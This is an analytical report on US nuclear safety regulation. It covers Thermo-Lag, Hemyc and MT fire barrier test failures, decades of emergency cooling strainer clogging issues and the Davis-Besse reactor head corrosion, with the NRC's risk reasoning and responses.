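Texas Utilities, which owned Comanche Peak, ran its own one-hour tests in June and August 1992. Plant workers built the samples from stock material using the plant's procedures. The NRC also paid for small tests of single panels at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The table includes the River Bend test for comparison.

| Sample | Rated time | Time to exceed 325°F | Other results |
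|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend, 30-inch tray, October 1989 | 3 hours | Within 60 min | Collapsed in under 90 min |
| Comanche Peak, 12-inch tray, June | 1 hour | Not exceeded | Passed |
| Comanche Peak, 30-inch tray, June | 1 hour | 25 min | Joint fully open at 41 min; circuits failed |
| Comanche Peak, 24-inch tray with T-section, August | 1 hour | 47 min | Five openings at joints and seams |
| Comanche Peak, 30-inch tray, August | 1 hour | 30 min | Five openings; about 700°F inside |
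| Panel, installed as the vendor advised | 1 hour | 22 min | Burned through at 46 min |
| Panel, installed the other way round | 1 hour | 34 min | Did not burn through |
| Panel, surface mesh held at the edges | 3 hours | 2 h 20 min | Did not burn through |
| Panel, surface mesh free at the edges | 3 hours | 45 min | Burned through at 1 h 20 min |

The trays failed mainly at joints and seams. The tests that the NRC accepted in the early 1980s could not have revealed this weakness because they used a sprayed coating, which has no panel joints to open. The single panels had no joints either, yet none lasted its rated time. At one point a sensor on the outside of the first panel read 1,716°F, slightly hotter than the furnace, because the panel was burning. The NRC did not consider these small tests definitive, but it concluded that owners should treat Thermo-Lag barriers as inoperable unless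 they had successful tests that applied to their own plants.

On 24 June, five days after the first tray failed, the NRC (1992) issued Bulletin 92-01, which covered small conduits and trays wider than 14 inches. A supplement on 28 August (NRC, 1992) extended it to all sizes and to walls, ceilings and equipment enclosures. The agency treated the bulletin as a compliance backfit, so it did not have to justify the cost. In December, Generic Letter 92-08 gave owners 120 days to report whether valid tests supported the barriers they had actually built.

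The NRC's Inspector General criticised the staff's role in 1992. In April, the review team had concluded that the staff's guidance to the industry was adequate but that owners might not have followed it as intended. In an August memorandum, *Planned Actions to Address the Issues*, the head of the reactor office, Murley (1992), agreed with the Inspector General's findings and acknowledged "shallow reviews", poor follow-up of earlier signs of trouble and weak management involvement in fire protection. The August account fits the record better, since the staff had seen trays fail in the Susquehanna test in 1982 and had known of the short times at WNP-2 since 1987.

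### Fire watches and slow repairs

Until they could repair the barriers, owners were to use measures such as fire watches, in which people patrol or guard an area to spot a fire early. The NRC staff considered the risk low because most of the rooms contained little fuel and had detectors or sprinklers, and the barriers gave some protection. Murley added that a real fire would heat up more slowly than a test furnace.

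These were good reasons to let plants run while owners arranged repairs, but many fire watches lasted for years. The Project on Government Oversight objected in 1996 that a fire watch can detect a fire but not stop it from spreading. By its count, owners had yet to replace Thermo-Lag at 80 reactors. That figure is probably too high, because the Associated Press reported in October 1996 that 46 plants still used it.

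Plant owners chose different remedies. Some moved cables so that duplicate systems no longer shared a room, while others replaced the barriers or strengthened them to match a tested design. Some found that they had installed Thermo-Lag where no rule required it. The variety made the repairs harder to check, and the NRC replaced its planned Thermo-Lag inspections with a broader fire protection programme.

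Several owners' completion dates slipped by six months to three years, according to the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (1998). That year the NRC issued orders, with the owners' consent, that made the dates binding at some of the slower plants. WNP-2 had to finish the work during its spring 1999 refuelling. Peach Bottom had until October 1999 (NRC, 1998), and Crystal River 3 had until 30 June 2000 (NRC, 1998), more than ten years after the River Bend test.

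The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, later alleged that many owners had not made the promised repairs. It said they relied instead, without NRC approval, on plans for workers to operate equipment by hand during a fire, and cited Crystal River as an example. If so, some owners met the deadlines in their orders without providing the protection they had agreed to.

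### Hemyc and MT

Generic Letter 92-08 requested action only on Thermo-Lag, but the NRC expected owners to consider whether their other fire barriers had similar problems. An industry committee began looking into this in August 1993. It reviewed the original tests of Hemyc, a barrier made of ceramic-fibre mats, which had been done by a Spanish laboratory in the early 1980s. In May 1994 the committee reported that Hemyc was built differently from Thermo-Lag and would not fail in the same ways. This did little to show that Hemyc would last an hour, because it could have had other weaknesses.

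In September 1993, the NRC ran small tests on several fire barrier materials. About a third of the samples performed unacceptably. The result for Hemyc, one of the materials, was inconclusive because the sample had not been installed as the manufacturer recommended.

In November 1999, inspectors at Shearon Harris in North Carolina reviewed the evidence for the plant's Hemyc fire barrier and for MT, a related barrier rated for three hours. The evidence rested on an insurer's test method that, by its own terms, was not equivalent to a fire-rating test. Inspectors then found gaps in the evidence for Hemyc at McGuire and Waterford. The NRC began a test programme in 2001 and completed the furnace tests in 2005. Hemyc lasted about 30 minutes instead of an hour, according to the NRC's *Quick Facts About Fire Barriers*. MT kept cables below their failure temperature for at least 87 minutes, less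 than half its rated time. The outer fabric of both barriers shrank and exposed the layers beneath, and steel supports carried heat inside.

In April 2006 the NRC issued Generic Letter 2006-03 (NRC, 2006), partly in response to a petition from the Nuclear Information and Resource Service. Owners had 60 days to say whether they relied on Hemyc or MT fire barriers, and the agency expected full compliance by 1 December 2007. *Hemyc and MT Electrical Raceway Fire Barrier System Closeout Actions* (Cunningham, 2008) lists 18 reactors that had used the materials. Some owners installed other products or protected the steel supports, and two reactors received exemptions. A year after the compliance deadline, nine reactors still depended on interim measures while their owners moved to a newer fire standard that takes risk into account.

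The NRC says it gave Hemyc low priority because even 30 minutes of protection, with detectors and sprinklers, should leave time to put out a fire. That may be true, but the agency could not have known Hemyc would last 30 minutes until it ran the tests. The NRC applied the lesson of Thermo-Lag only in part. Its inspectors did eventually question the test evidence, and the agency ran its own tests, but not until more than twelve years after Generic Letter 92-08.

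The NRC had also tightened its test criteria in March 1994, including where laboratories must place temperature sensors. According to PCI Promatec's 2010 *Comments to Draft Report of NUREG-1924*, plants have since installed almost no barrier of this kind except 3M Interam. PCI Promatec supplies fire barriers, so it has an interest in the matter. If the company is right, plants have better test evidence than they had for Thermo-Lag, but many again depend on one manufacturer's product.

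## Why did clogging of emergency cooling strainers take decades to settle?

Nobody can test an emergency cooling strainer in the plant where it is installed, because that would mean breaking a large pipe and letting the debris wash down. Fire barriers are easier to test because a laboratory can put a piece in a furnace. For strainers, engineers have to rely on models and on tests at other sites, and they disputed the results for years. The NRC declared clogging an unresolved safety issue in January 1979 and closed its last generic issue on the subject in July 2019.

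### How a strainer clogs

Steam and water bursting from a broken pipe can strip insulation from equipment and paint from walls. Water from the break and from the containment sprays then carries the debris to the sump of a PWR or the pool of a BWR. When the emergency pumps draw in that water, they pull the debris onto the strainer.

Glass-fibre and mineral-wool insulation causes much of the clogging. The fibres form a mat across the strainer that traps fine particles of paint, dust and dirt that would otherwise pass through the holes. Fibre and particles together can restrict the flow far more than the same amount of either alone. A mat an eighth of an inch thick can be enough, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2004). The original strainers at the South Texas Project, a plant with two PWRs, had an area of 56 square feet. About half a cubic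 foot of fibre would have covered that area to an eighth of an inch.

A pump needs enough pressure at its inlet to keep the water from boiling, and after an accident the water is already hot. Engineers call the pressure above this minimum the net positive suction head margin. If a clogged strainer lowers the pressure by more than this margin, steam bubbles form and collapse inside the pump. This cavitation reduces the flow and can wreck the pump.

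The containment sprays draw on the same water, so a clogged strainer can stop the cooling of both the core and the containment. Some fibre also passes through the strainer and can lodge in the fuel. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station, Unit 1* (2021) points out that the core may then overheat even though the sprays can still cool the containment.

### The first closure, in 1985

The 1979 unresolved safety issue, numbered A-43, covered three concerns: whirlpools in the sump might draw air into the pumps, debris might block the strainers, and the pumps might fail after taking in air and grit. Tests showed that air was less of a problem than engineers had feared. The effect of debris depended on each plant's layout and insulation, so the NRC's *Containment Emergency Sump Performance* (1985) concluded that debris had to be dealt with plant by plant.

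In October 1985 the NRC staff presented new guidance on strainer clogging, but it applied only to future plants and designs, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Owners of existing plants received Generic Letter 85-22 for information. It recommended that they use the guidance when they replaced insulation, but the NRC would have to treat any requirement to use it as a plant-specific backfit. The official catalogue still records that the issue was "RESOLVED and new requirements were established".

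The agency had weighed the risk and decided that it did not justify changes at existing plants. That decision depended on estimates of how much debris a pipe break would produce and how fast the debris would reach the strainers. An accident in Sweden soon cast doubt on both estimates.

### Barsebäck

On 28 July 1992, Barsebäck 2, a Swedish BWR, was restarting after its annual shutdown. It was at 1 or 2 per cent of full power when a safety valve opened and released steam into the containment. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992), the steam knocked off 440 pounds of mineral wool, and about half of it washed into the pool. Two of the plant's five strainers were in use, and both became partly plugged. Within about an hour, one pump showed signs of cavitation. The plant's safety analysis had assumed that the strainers would not need cleaning for the first ten hours.

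The operators cleared the strainers by reversing the flow and shut the plant down safely. They had plenty of time because the reactor was barely running and no pipe had broken. Sweden's regulator reasoned that operators might have too little time to do the same after a large pipe break at full power, according to an event report published by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. The regulator kept Barsebäck 2 and four similar reactors shut until the problem was solved.

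*The CSNI/PWG-1 international task group on ECCS reliability* recounts that regulators in other countries had also considered clogging resolved, and that many in Europe had followed American guidance on strainers. The mistake had therefore spread through shared analysis, much as confidence in Thermo-Lag did. In September 1992 the NRC told American plant owners that it was reconsidering its 1985 conclusion, but it didn't ask them to do anything.

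Strainers at American BWRs then clogged without any pipe break. At Perry in Ohio, fibres from air filters and fine corrosion particles clogged strainers in 1993. At Limerick in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened in September 1995, and a pump cooling the pool began to cavitate because a mat of fibre and sludge had covered its strainer. None of this debris was insulation torn off by a jet, so a plant with little fibrous insulation could not assume it was safe.

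The NRC first responded with a bulletin in 1993 that asked owners to remove temporary fibrous material from the containment. Bulletin 96-03, in May 1996, asked BWR owners to protect their strainers against the debris from a pipe break, and most installed much larger ones. The NRC completed its reviews of BWRs in 2001, nine years after Barsebäck, but it later had to ask whether new findings about PWRs also applied to BWRs.

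### Eight years before the generic letter

PWRs took much longer. In September 1996 the NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 to find out whether their sumps had the same weakness. According to the NRC's *Issue 191*, the agency at first classed the issue as "nearly-resolved" because a plan of action existed. In 1998 it gave the issue a HIGH rank.

In July 2001 NRC researchers finished calculations for 69 cases that approximated the country's PWRs. They concluded that clogging was a credible concern and that each plant needed its own evaluation. In June 2003 Bulletin 2003-01 asked owners either to confirm that their sumps met the rules or to describe their interim measures to reduce the risk. The staff knew that owners might be unable to confirm compliance, because nobody yet had an adequate method for the evaluation. All the owners chose interim measures, such as training operators to recognise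 a clogged strainer and cleaning the containment more thoroughly.

The NRC then issued Generic Letter 2004-02 on 13 September 2004. It invoked 10 CFR 50.54(f), so plant owners had to answer. They were to evaluate their sumps with up-to-date methods and make any changes needed. By September 2005 all had promised to modify their strainers, except the owners of three plants that had done so within the previous five years.

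The Nuclear Energy Institute had proposed a common method in May 2004. It treats the region where the jet from a break destroys a given material as a sphere, called the zone of influence. The analyst estimates how much debris the sphere contains, how much of it reaches the strainer and how much pressure the flow loses there.

The NRC accepted the method that December, with corrections that nearly all increased the estimated amount of debris. The industry had used jets of air to measure the pressure needed to destroy insulation. A real break would release steam and water, which might do more damage, so the staff lowered those pressures by 40 per cent. The industry had also assumed that paint qualified to survive an accident would come off only within one pipe diameter of the break, while all unqualified paint would fail wherever it was. The staff wanted plants without their own data to use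 ten diameters for qualified paint, which makes the sphere around the break a thousand times larger in volume. They also rejected an assumption that large pieces of debris would never move.

### Larger strainers and new problems

South Texas replaced its 56-square-foot strainers with 1,880-square-foot ones. In the simplest approximation, the pressure lost across a mat of debris is proportional to the mat's thickness and to the speed of the water. For the same debris and flow, a strainer 34 times larger reduces both by a factor of 34, which would cut the pressure loss by a factor of more than 1,000. The real gain is less certain, because a thin mat full of particles can resist the flow more than a thicker one of loose fibre. But it takes about 20 cubic feet of fibre to form an eighth-inch mat on the larger strainer, compared with about half a cubic foot on the old one.

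Chemical reactions complicated the calculation. In tests from 2004 to August 2005, the NRC and the industry imitated the water that would collect in a sump after an accident. Chemicals dissolved from materials in the containment, then formed solids that could block a fibre mat. Plants that used trisodium phosphate to control the water's acidity were particularly affected, because phosphate combines with calcium from some kinds of insulation. Owners were committing to new strainers just as these results arrived, and many had to do more testing.

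The next concern was fibre that passes through the strainer into the core. A clean strainer stops less fibre than one already covered by a mat of it, so a large strainer may let more through before the mat forms. The NRC accepted a limit of 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly for plants that wanted to use its approved methods. For a core of 193 assemblies, the number at South Texas, the limit was about 6.4 pounds. To stay within it, most of the fibre torn loose in a large pipe break would have to stay on the strainer or never reach it.

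The NRC's *PWR Sump Performance* says the remaining difficulty is showing that a test on a model of the sump is close enough to what would happen in the plant. After NRC staff reviews, owners often repeated tests under different assumptions. In March 2010 the staff rejected vendor tests that some owners had used to claim that a break would produce less debris.

The following month, industry representatives argued that a pipe would probably leak long before it broke, so operators would find the leak and shut the plant down. The NRC already accepted this reasoning for some purposes, but its staff concluded that it was not appropriate here. The emergency cooling system exists for when such expectations turn out to be wrong, and the cracks at Duane Arnold in 1978 had shown that a pipe can weaken badly without leaking much.

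In December 2012 the commissioners approved three options for closing the issue:

| Option | What the owner had to show | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With approved methods, that less than 15 grams of fibre per assembly would reach the core | No special extension |
| 2a | With further tests and analysis, that the core could tolerate more fibre | More time, with interim measures |
| 2b | That debris adds very little to the risk of core damage | More time, with interim measures |
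| 3 | Adequate strainers by approved methods, and low risk from fibre in the core | Separate treatment of strainers and core |

Nineteen reactors with little fibrous insulation took the first option, and the NRC had closed its reviews of all of them by May 2016. Most of the others needed more time.

### The South Texas method

The South Texas Project nuclear plant had a lot of fibrous insulation that its owner did not want to remove. *Generic Safety Issue 191* (Billings, Kaspar and Kee, 2018) describes how the plant tried to show that the risk was too small to justify removing it. Billings and Kaspar worked for the plant's operator, and the effort also involved four universities, Los Alamos National Laboratory and seven utilities.

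The plant had tested its new strainers on the assumption that a pipe break would destroy its fibrous insulation within 7 pipe diameters. The NRC later set the distance at 17. For a 31-inch pipe, this increases the radius of the spherical destruction zone from about 18 feet to 44, and its volume 14-fold. Walls limit the damage, but the tests no longer covered the largest breaks.

The team first tried to simulate the break, the movement of debris, the chemistry, the strainers and the flow through the fuel. In 30-day tests, chemicals had a negligible effect on the strainers, and the team could form large amounts of solids only under extreme conditions. In its computer model, one unblocked fuel assembly let in enough water to keep the fuel cladding below 800°F. But the team could not determine how pressure loss depends on the mixture of debris and the order in which it arrives. Billings and colleagues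 write that understanding this fully would take a "truly vast" amount of testing.

In late 2014 the team switched to a simpler method called RoverD, for "risk over deterministic", which works as follows:

1. Take the amount of fine fibre that the strainers had withstood in tests, which was 191.78 pounds.
2. For each of about 628 places where a pipe might break, find the smallest break that would send more fibre than that to the strainers.
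3. If no break at that place could do so, count the place as safe.
4. Otherwise, assume that every break of that size or larger damages the core, and add up how often such breaks should occur.

Only 53 cases failed the test in step 3. Together they added about 0.15 in a million per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, well below the one in a million that the NRC regards as very small. The method cautiously assumes the worst outcome after a large break, but it relies on expert estimates of how often large pipes break. Experience can hardly check those estimates because such breaks are so rare.

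The NRC approved the plant's application in July 2017, after the owner answered more than 390 formal questions. The approval allowed both reactors to keep their fibrous insulation. The owner estimated that this saved about $43 million and spared workers a collective dose of 176 rem.

The owner argued that the radiation dose from removing the insulation would outweigh the safety gain. A rough check using figures from the NRC's old ranking formula supports this. The two reactors each had about 30 years left on their licences, or 60 reactor-years in total, so the added chance of core damage over that time was about 9 in a million. If such an accident exposed the public to 2.7 million person-rem, removing the insulation would prevent an expected 24 person-rem at most. The workers would receive about seven times as much. The work would also cost about $1.8 million per person-rem prevented, compared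 with the formula's limit of $2,000.

The conclusion would change if large breaks were seven or more times as likely as the experts estimated. The workers' dose is also certain and spread over people who accept it as part of their job, whereas the public's dose is an average over a very unlikely disaster. Still, the gap is wide enough that keeping the insulation was probably the right decision at South Texas. But if all 63 PWRs had the same added risk, the country's yearly chance of core damage would rise by about 1 in 100,000, and no single plant's application would show that increase.

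### Regulatory malpractice?

The Union of Concerned Scientists called its report on strainer clogging *Regulatory Malpractice*. In *Glass Half Full?*, written for the same group, Lochbaum (2010) complained that the NRC still had questions about 34 of the country's 69 PWRs, 31 years after the agency first told the White House of the problem. Lochbaum argued that the generic issues programme let owners run plants with known faults in exchange for "an IOU" to repair them later.

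Lochbaum also cited a report from Sandia National Laboratories that rated clogging "very likely" at 53 PWRs after a large break. One was Davis-Besse, where corrosion nearly opened a hole in the reactor vessel's head in 2002. Lochbaum wrote that if the hole had opened, the emergency pumps would have failed to keep the core covered. The number 53 probably comes from the 69 cases calculated in 2001. If so, it applies to strainers that owners had since replaced and is weak evidence about the danger in 2010.

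In its defence, the NRC argued that plants could run safely while the work continued. Its *Resolution Schedule* says that the agency had reviewed owners' interim measures and would act at once if it found unsafe conditions at any plant. By the time Lochbaum wrote, every owner had a much larger strainer, and some had replaced fibrous insulation with metal foil, whose debris is less likely to reach a strainer or block it. A break large enough to challenge the new strainers was also very unlikely, and an open question about a test did not mean that the pumps would fail.

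That is a good defence of the delay after about 2008, when most of the new strainers were in place, but a much weaker one of the delay before then. PWRs ran with their small original strainers for more than a decade after Barsebäck, and the NRC did not ask their owners for interim measures until 2003. Those measures needed no advanced model of debris, so the NRC could have asked for them in 1992, when Sweden was keeping five reactors shut.

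The delay after 2004 is easier to excuse, because the tests kept finding real problems. But the NRC had made its task harder by closing A-43 without asking any plant for an evaluation. If owners had begun to measure and test in 1985, they might have found the problems with chemicals and fuel before they designed the new strainers.

### After the closure

The NRC closed Generic Safety Issue 191 in July 2019 because it considered the technical questions well understood and the larger strainers sufficient. The generic letter still stayed open at each plant until the owner had given an adequate answer. At many plants, the remaining question was how much fibre the fuel could tolerate, and the staff published guidance on that two months after the issue was closed.

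The owner of Virgil C. Summer in South Carolina sent its first answer to the letter in March 2005 and its last in June 2021. The NRC closed the letter for that plant in September 2021. By then the owner had fitted two strainers with a combined area of more than 5,000 square feet, installed racks to catch large debris and replaced twelve valves. It had also sampled the dust in the containment and allowed for 105 pounds of it, including a 50 per cent margin. The owner of Point Beach in Wisconsin did not submit a risk-based answer until July 2022.

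The NRC also stopped pursuing the letter at plants whose owners had formally said they would close them. This was reasonable if the plants closed on time, but Palisades did not. In January 2017 its owner, Entergy, said it would close the plant in October 2018, and the following month the NRC told the company it did not have to do anything more. Entergy then postponed the shutdown until 2022. It drew up a new schedule for the sump work but cancelled its remaining commitments in 2019, and the plant ran for about three more years without finishing the work.

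Holtec's plan to restart Palisades has reopened the question. In December 2024 Fleming, the company's vice president for licensing, told the NRC that the plant still owed an answer to the 2004 letter. Holtec planned to test strainers in the second half of 2025 and send its final answer, using a risk-based method, by mid-2026, though it warned that the dates might change. Any insulation it had to remove could stay until the first refuelling shutdown after the NRC approved the analysis. If the method did not work, Holtec would have two more refuelling shutdowns, about three years at the usual interval, to satisfy the NRC in another way. Palisades could therefore run for some time before anyone settles whether its insulation must be removed, even though the NRC's list of generic issues is empty.

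## How was the corrosion at Davis-Besse missed, and what followed for other plants?

A clogged strainer is dangerous only after something has broken open the reactor's cooling system. Such a break nearly happened at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In early March 2002, workers there were repairing a cracked nozzle in the head of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew the machining tool, the nozzle tipped sideways, although the steel around it should have held it upright. Beside it they found a cavity about 5 inches wide and 7 inches long. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of the head's carbon steel to a thin stainless steel lining.

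According to the NRC's *U.S. Plant Experience With Alloy 600 Cracking and Boric Acid Corrosion*, the exposed lining was between 0.199 and 0.314 inches thick and covered about 16.5 square inches. At the reactor's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch, the water inside pushed on that patch with roughly 35,000 pounds of force. The lining, which was meant to protect the steel from corrosion and was not designed to hold pressure, had bulged outwards.

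### From a cracked nozzle to a hole in the head

The head had 69 nozzles, each about 4 inches across and welded in place. They were made of Alloy 600, the nickel alloy that also cracked in steam generators. A crack running lengthwise through a nozzle's wall can let reactor water seep into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head. A crack running around the nozzle is more obviously dangerous, because pressure may eventually eject the nozzle and let coolant escape through the hole.

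The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the chain reaction. Most of the water that leaks from a hot reactor flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do little harm. But if the deposit stays wet, evaporation concentrates the acid, which then dissolves carbon steel. Tests had shown corrosion rates of up to 4 inches a year, fast enough to go through the Davis-Besse head in about 20 months.

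FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. The licence allowed 40 times as much leakage from unidentified sources, but none through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles.

### A known problem that seemed slow

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. Boric acid had corroded the heads of two other American reactors, Turkey Point 4 and Salem 2, in 1987. The NRC then issued Generic Letter 88-05, which asked owners of pressurised water reactors about their programmes for controlling such corrosion. In 1991 a pressure test at Bugey 3 in France revealed a leak through a lengthwise crack in a head nozzle. Bugey also had a crack running around a nozzle, but engineers did not fully appreciate its importance at the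 time.

The American owners' groups concluded that lengthwise cracks had little safety significance and that cracks running around a nozzle were improbable. They recognised that leaking acid could corrode the head, but expected workers to see the deposits long before the damage became dangerous. The NRC agreed on 19 November 1993, but reserved judgement on cracks running around the nozzle. It also encouraged the industry to develop better systems for detecting small leaks, but owners did not install them.

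That conclusion depended on careful inspections at every plant, and the NRC did little to check them. In an audit published in 1990, it had rated Davis-Besse's corrosion programme satisfactory but recommended formal training for inspectors and written records of their work. It never checked whether the plant followed this advice, and the owner later found no evidence that the plant had. The NRC also had a procedure for inspecting such programmes, but never used it at Davis-Besse and cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors seldom used it anywhere.

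In 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute estimated that a leak would take more than six years to reduce a head's strength below the required margins. It treated nozzle cracking as mainly an economic matter. The NRC disagreed, and in April 1997 sent Generic Letter 97-01 to ask owners how they would monitor the nozzles. The owners' groups replied on behalf of their members. In November 1999 the NRC closed the letter for Davis-Besse in standard wording, without an inspection. The NRC had also asked in the generic letter about resin beads escaping from water purifiers, which can damage nozzles. Davis-Besse had suffered a burst of resin in 1998, but the closing letter did not mention it.

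France and Japan acted more firmly than the United States. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the case, reports that French regulators required extensive nozzle tests at refuelling shutdowns. French plants found it cheaper to replace a head once it showed signs of cracking. Japan replaced the heads it considered most susceptible before any cracks appeared.

Between 1980 and early 2002 the NRC issued 17 generic communications on boric acid leakage or corrosion. Davis-Besse had therefore received many warnings, but few NRC staff had checked how the plant responded to them. None of the NRC's numbered generic issues dealt directly with nozzle cracking or boric acid corrosion. One partly covered corroded fasteners, and the NRC had classed it as resolved in 1991.

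### Rust and clogged filters

Signs also appeared inside the plant. Until mid-1998, unidentified leakage from the cooling system was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, leakage stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, well above the old level but far below the limit of 1 gallon.

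Boric acid also collected in the air coolers inside the containment. Workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and GAO found that the company came to treat this as routine maintenance. The filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but from 1998 boric acid clogged them so often that the monitors stopped working hundreds of times. The filters also contained rust, a product of corroding carbon steel.

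During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured boric acid on the head. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to one of the NRC's two resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember them. He told GAO that he would not have thought them significant and would have expected the company to clean the head before restarting. The company did not finish cleaning it because the restart schedule limited the time available. Workers could reach the head only through 5-by-7-inch openings, and the company had put off improving access for over a decade, mainly because of the cost.

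The deposits had a plausible innocent explanation, because flanges above the head often leaked in reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox and had leaked at Davis-Besse throughout its life. Staff at both the plant and the NRC assumed that acid on such a hot surface would be dry and harmless, but in earlier events elsewhere, supposedly dry deposits had turned out to be wet underneath.

The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and its regional managers were busy with more troubled plants. In 2000 the agency also stopped including minor matters in inspection reports, so leakage within the limits no longer appeared in them. The higher threshold it adopted in 2026 could hide similar clues.

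### The decision to wait until February

In early 2001, inspections at Oconee in South Carolina found extensive cracks running around several nozzles in Unit 3, the kind of damage that the owners' groups had called improbable. On 3 August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01. The industry ranked the country's 69 PWRs by how long and how hot their heads had run, compared with Oconee 3. Five reactors were already known to have cracks, and seven others, including Davis-Besse, were in the most susceptible group. The NRC wanted these plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

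FirstEnergy proposed to wait for its refuelling shutdown, due to begin on 31 March 2002. The NRC staff began drafting an order that would close the plant at the end of December. One version, *Order Modifying License*, has blanks for the names of the licensee and the plant, so the staff may have meant it for any owner who missed the deadline.

The agency had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant that might be unsafe but had not clearly broken a rule. Its staff instead used the five tests in the guidance for approving licence changes. They asked whether Davis-Besse would meet inspection requirements, keep enough layers of defence, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage and monitor the nozzles. In mid-September the staff concluded that the plant met only the inspection requirements.

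At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to prevent it. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the head's temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days.

One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing", which is about right for the temperature change. By the formula the NRC adopted in 2003, running at 598°F instead of 605°F for seven weeks would reduce the nozzles' aging by about two weeks. The head had by then accumulated the equivalent of about 19 years at 600°F. The operator would have mattered more, but the NRC learned after its decision that the operator would also have other duties.

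NRC officials told GAO that they had needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but nobody could get that proof without shutting the plant down. The indirect evidence was strong. Cracked and leaking nozzles had been found at all six other Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. In its comments on a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) denied that a weak legal case had stopped the order. It said that nobody had raised a legal objection to the draft order, and if so, the agency could have ordered the shutdown but chose not to.

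The NRC's reasons for its decision are hard to reconstruct because it kept no record of the key meetings and took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that a wish to spare the company money had largely driven the decision. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no records that could settle the matter.

### How the NRC estimated the risk

The estimate behind the decision had four steps:

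1. A nozzle at Davis-Besse would fail and cause a loss-of-coolant accident about once in 50 years.
2. Such an accident would damage the core about once in 370 times.
3. Multiplying the two gives an added core damage frequency of about 5.4 in 100,000 per year.
4. For the seven weeks from 31 December to 16 February, the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 5 in a million. Simple proportion gives about 7 in a million.

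Under the borrowed guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a change that raised core damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 per year. GAO compared the yearly figure in step 3 with this limit and concluded that the risk was too high. The NRC replied that the yearly figure was only an intermediate step, because it had never considered letting the plant run for another year without an inspection. It argued that seven weeks of extra risk, averaged over a year, raised the frequency by only about 5 in a million, which was within the acceptable range.

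The NRC's method is a reasonable measure of total exposure, which depends on how long the plant runs, but it would let even a very dangerous plant pass if the wait were short enough. Other NRC guidance limits temporary increases in the chance of core damage to 5 in 10 million, and the increase at Davis-Besse was about ten times that. The NRC replied that this limit applied only to equipment temporarily out of service.

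A more serious fault in the estimate was that both methods covered nozzles breaking off but not acid dissolving the head. GAO's three consultants, all professors of nuclear engineering, thought the staff should have anticipated corrosion. They also criticised the NRC for not calculating the uncertainty, which they expected to be large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

Another gap in FirstEnergy's own calculation was that it excluded the four nozzles at the centre of the head, because an analysis had found that they were not susceptible to cracks running around them. Three of the four turned out to have cracks right through their walls, including the one beside the cavity.

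The second step of the NRC's estimate may also have been too optimistic. In a similar estimate a national laboratory made for the agency, nearly all of the chance of core damage came from the failure of pumps that recirculate water from the sump. A clogged strainer, which Lochbaum expected, would have made that failure much more likely. Separate regulatory programmes covered the faults in the head and the strainer, but one accident could have involved both.

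In its defence, the NRC said that it must rely on licensees for accurate information and had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head. At the six sister plants, small leaks onto the head had left dry crystals and caused no corrosion. The information from FirstEnergy was false. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove the company's employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay. A jury later convicted two people of concealing facts and making false statements. The NRC separately fined the company $5.45 million.

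False information from FirstEnergy explains much of the error in the autumn of 2001, but not why the corrosion was missed in the years before. The NRC's own inspectors had seen the clogged filters and the dirty air coolers, and FirstEnergy had not misled them about either.

### How close the lining was to failure

In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months after 16 February 2002 before the head failed. The range was wide because the lining had a complex network of cracks, and nobody knew how fast the cracks or the cavity were growing. At the lower end of the range, the head would have failed about two weeks after 31 March, FirstEnergy's preferred shutdown date. If workers had overlooked the cavity during that shutdown and restarted the plant, the head would have failed well before the next refuelling, about two years later,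 even at the upper end.

The cavity may have grown over several years or mostly within a few months. In April 2002 FirstEnergy told the NRC that corrosion had begun as early as 1996 and continued for about five years. In 2007 it submitted a different account by the consultants Exponent and Altran, prepared for an arbitration case involving the industry's insurer. The consultants attributed most of the cavity to the last four or five months of operation, beginning in October or November 2001.

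The NRC has argued that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. If the consultants were right, the cavity would have been smaller then, and much of the damage occurred in the extra seven weeks. The company had a financial interest in the arbitration, so the consultants' account calls for some caution. In 2007 the NRC staff asked only whether the agency's new inspection rules would catch damage that grew so fast, and did not judge whether the account was correct.

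### What the NRC accepted and rejected

The task force blamed the industry, FirstEnergy and the NRC for failing to learn from earlier events. It also found that FirstEnergy had neglected safety problems at the plant and that the NRC had not pieced together the information it had. In November 2002 senior NRC managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations. GAO, which split two of the accepted recommendations in its count, reported that the agency had completed 21 by March 2004 and that seven others had no completion date. The Inspector General's 2005 audit of generic communications followed up one of the task force's concerns.

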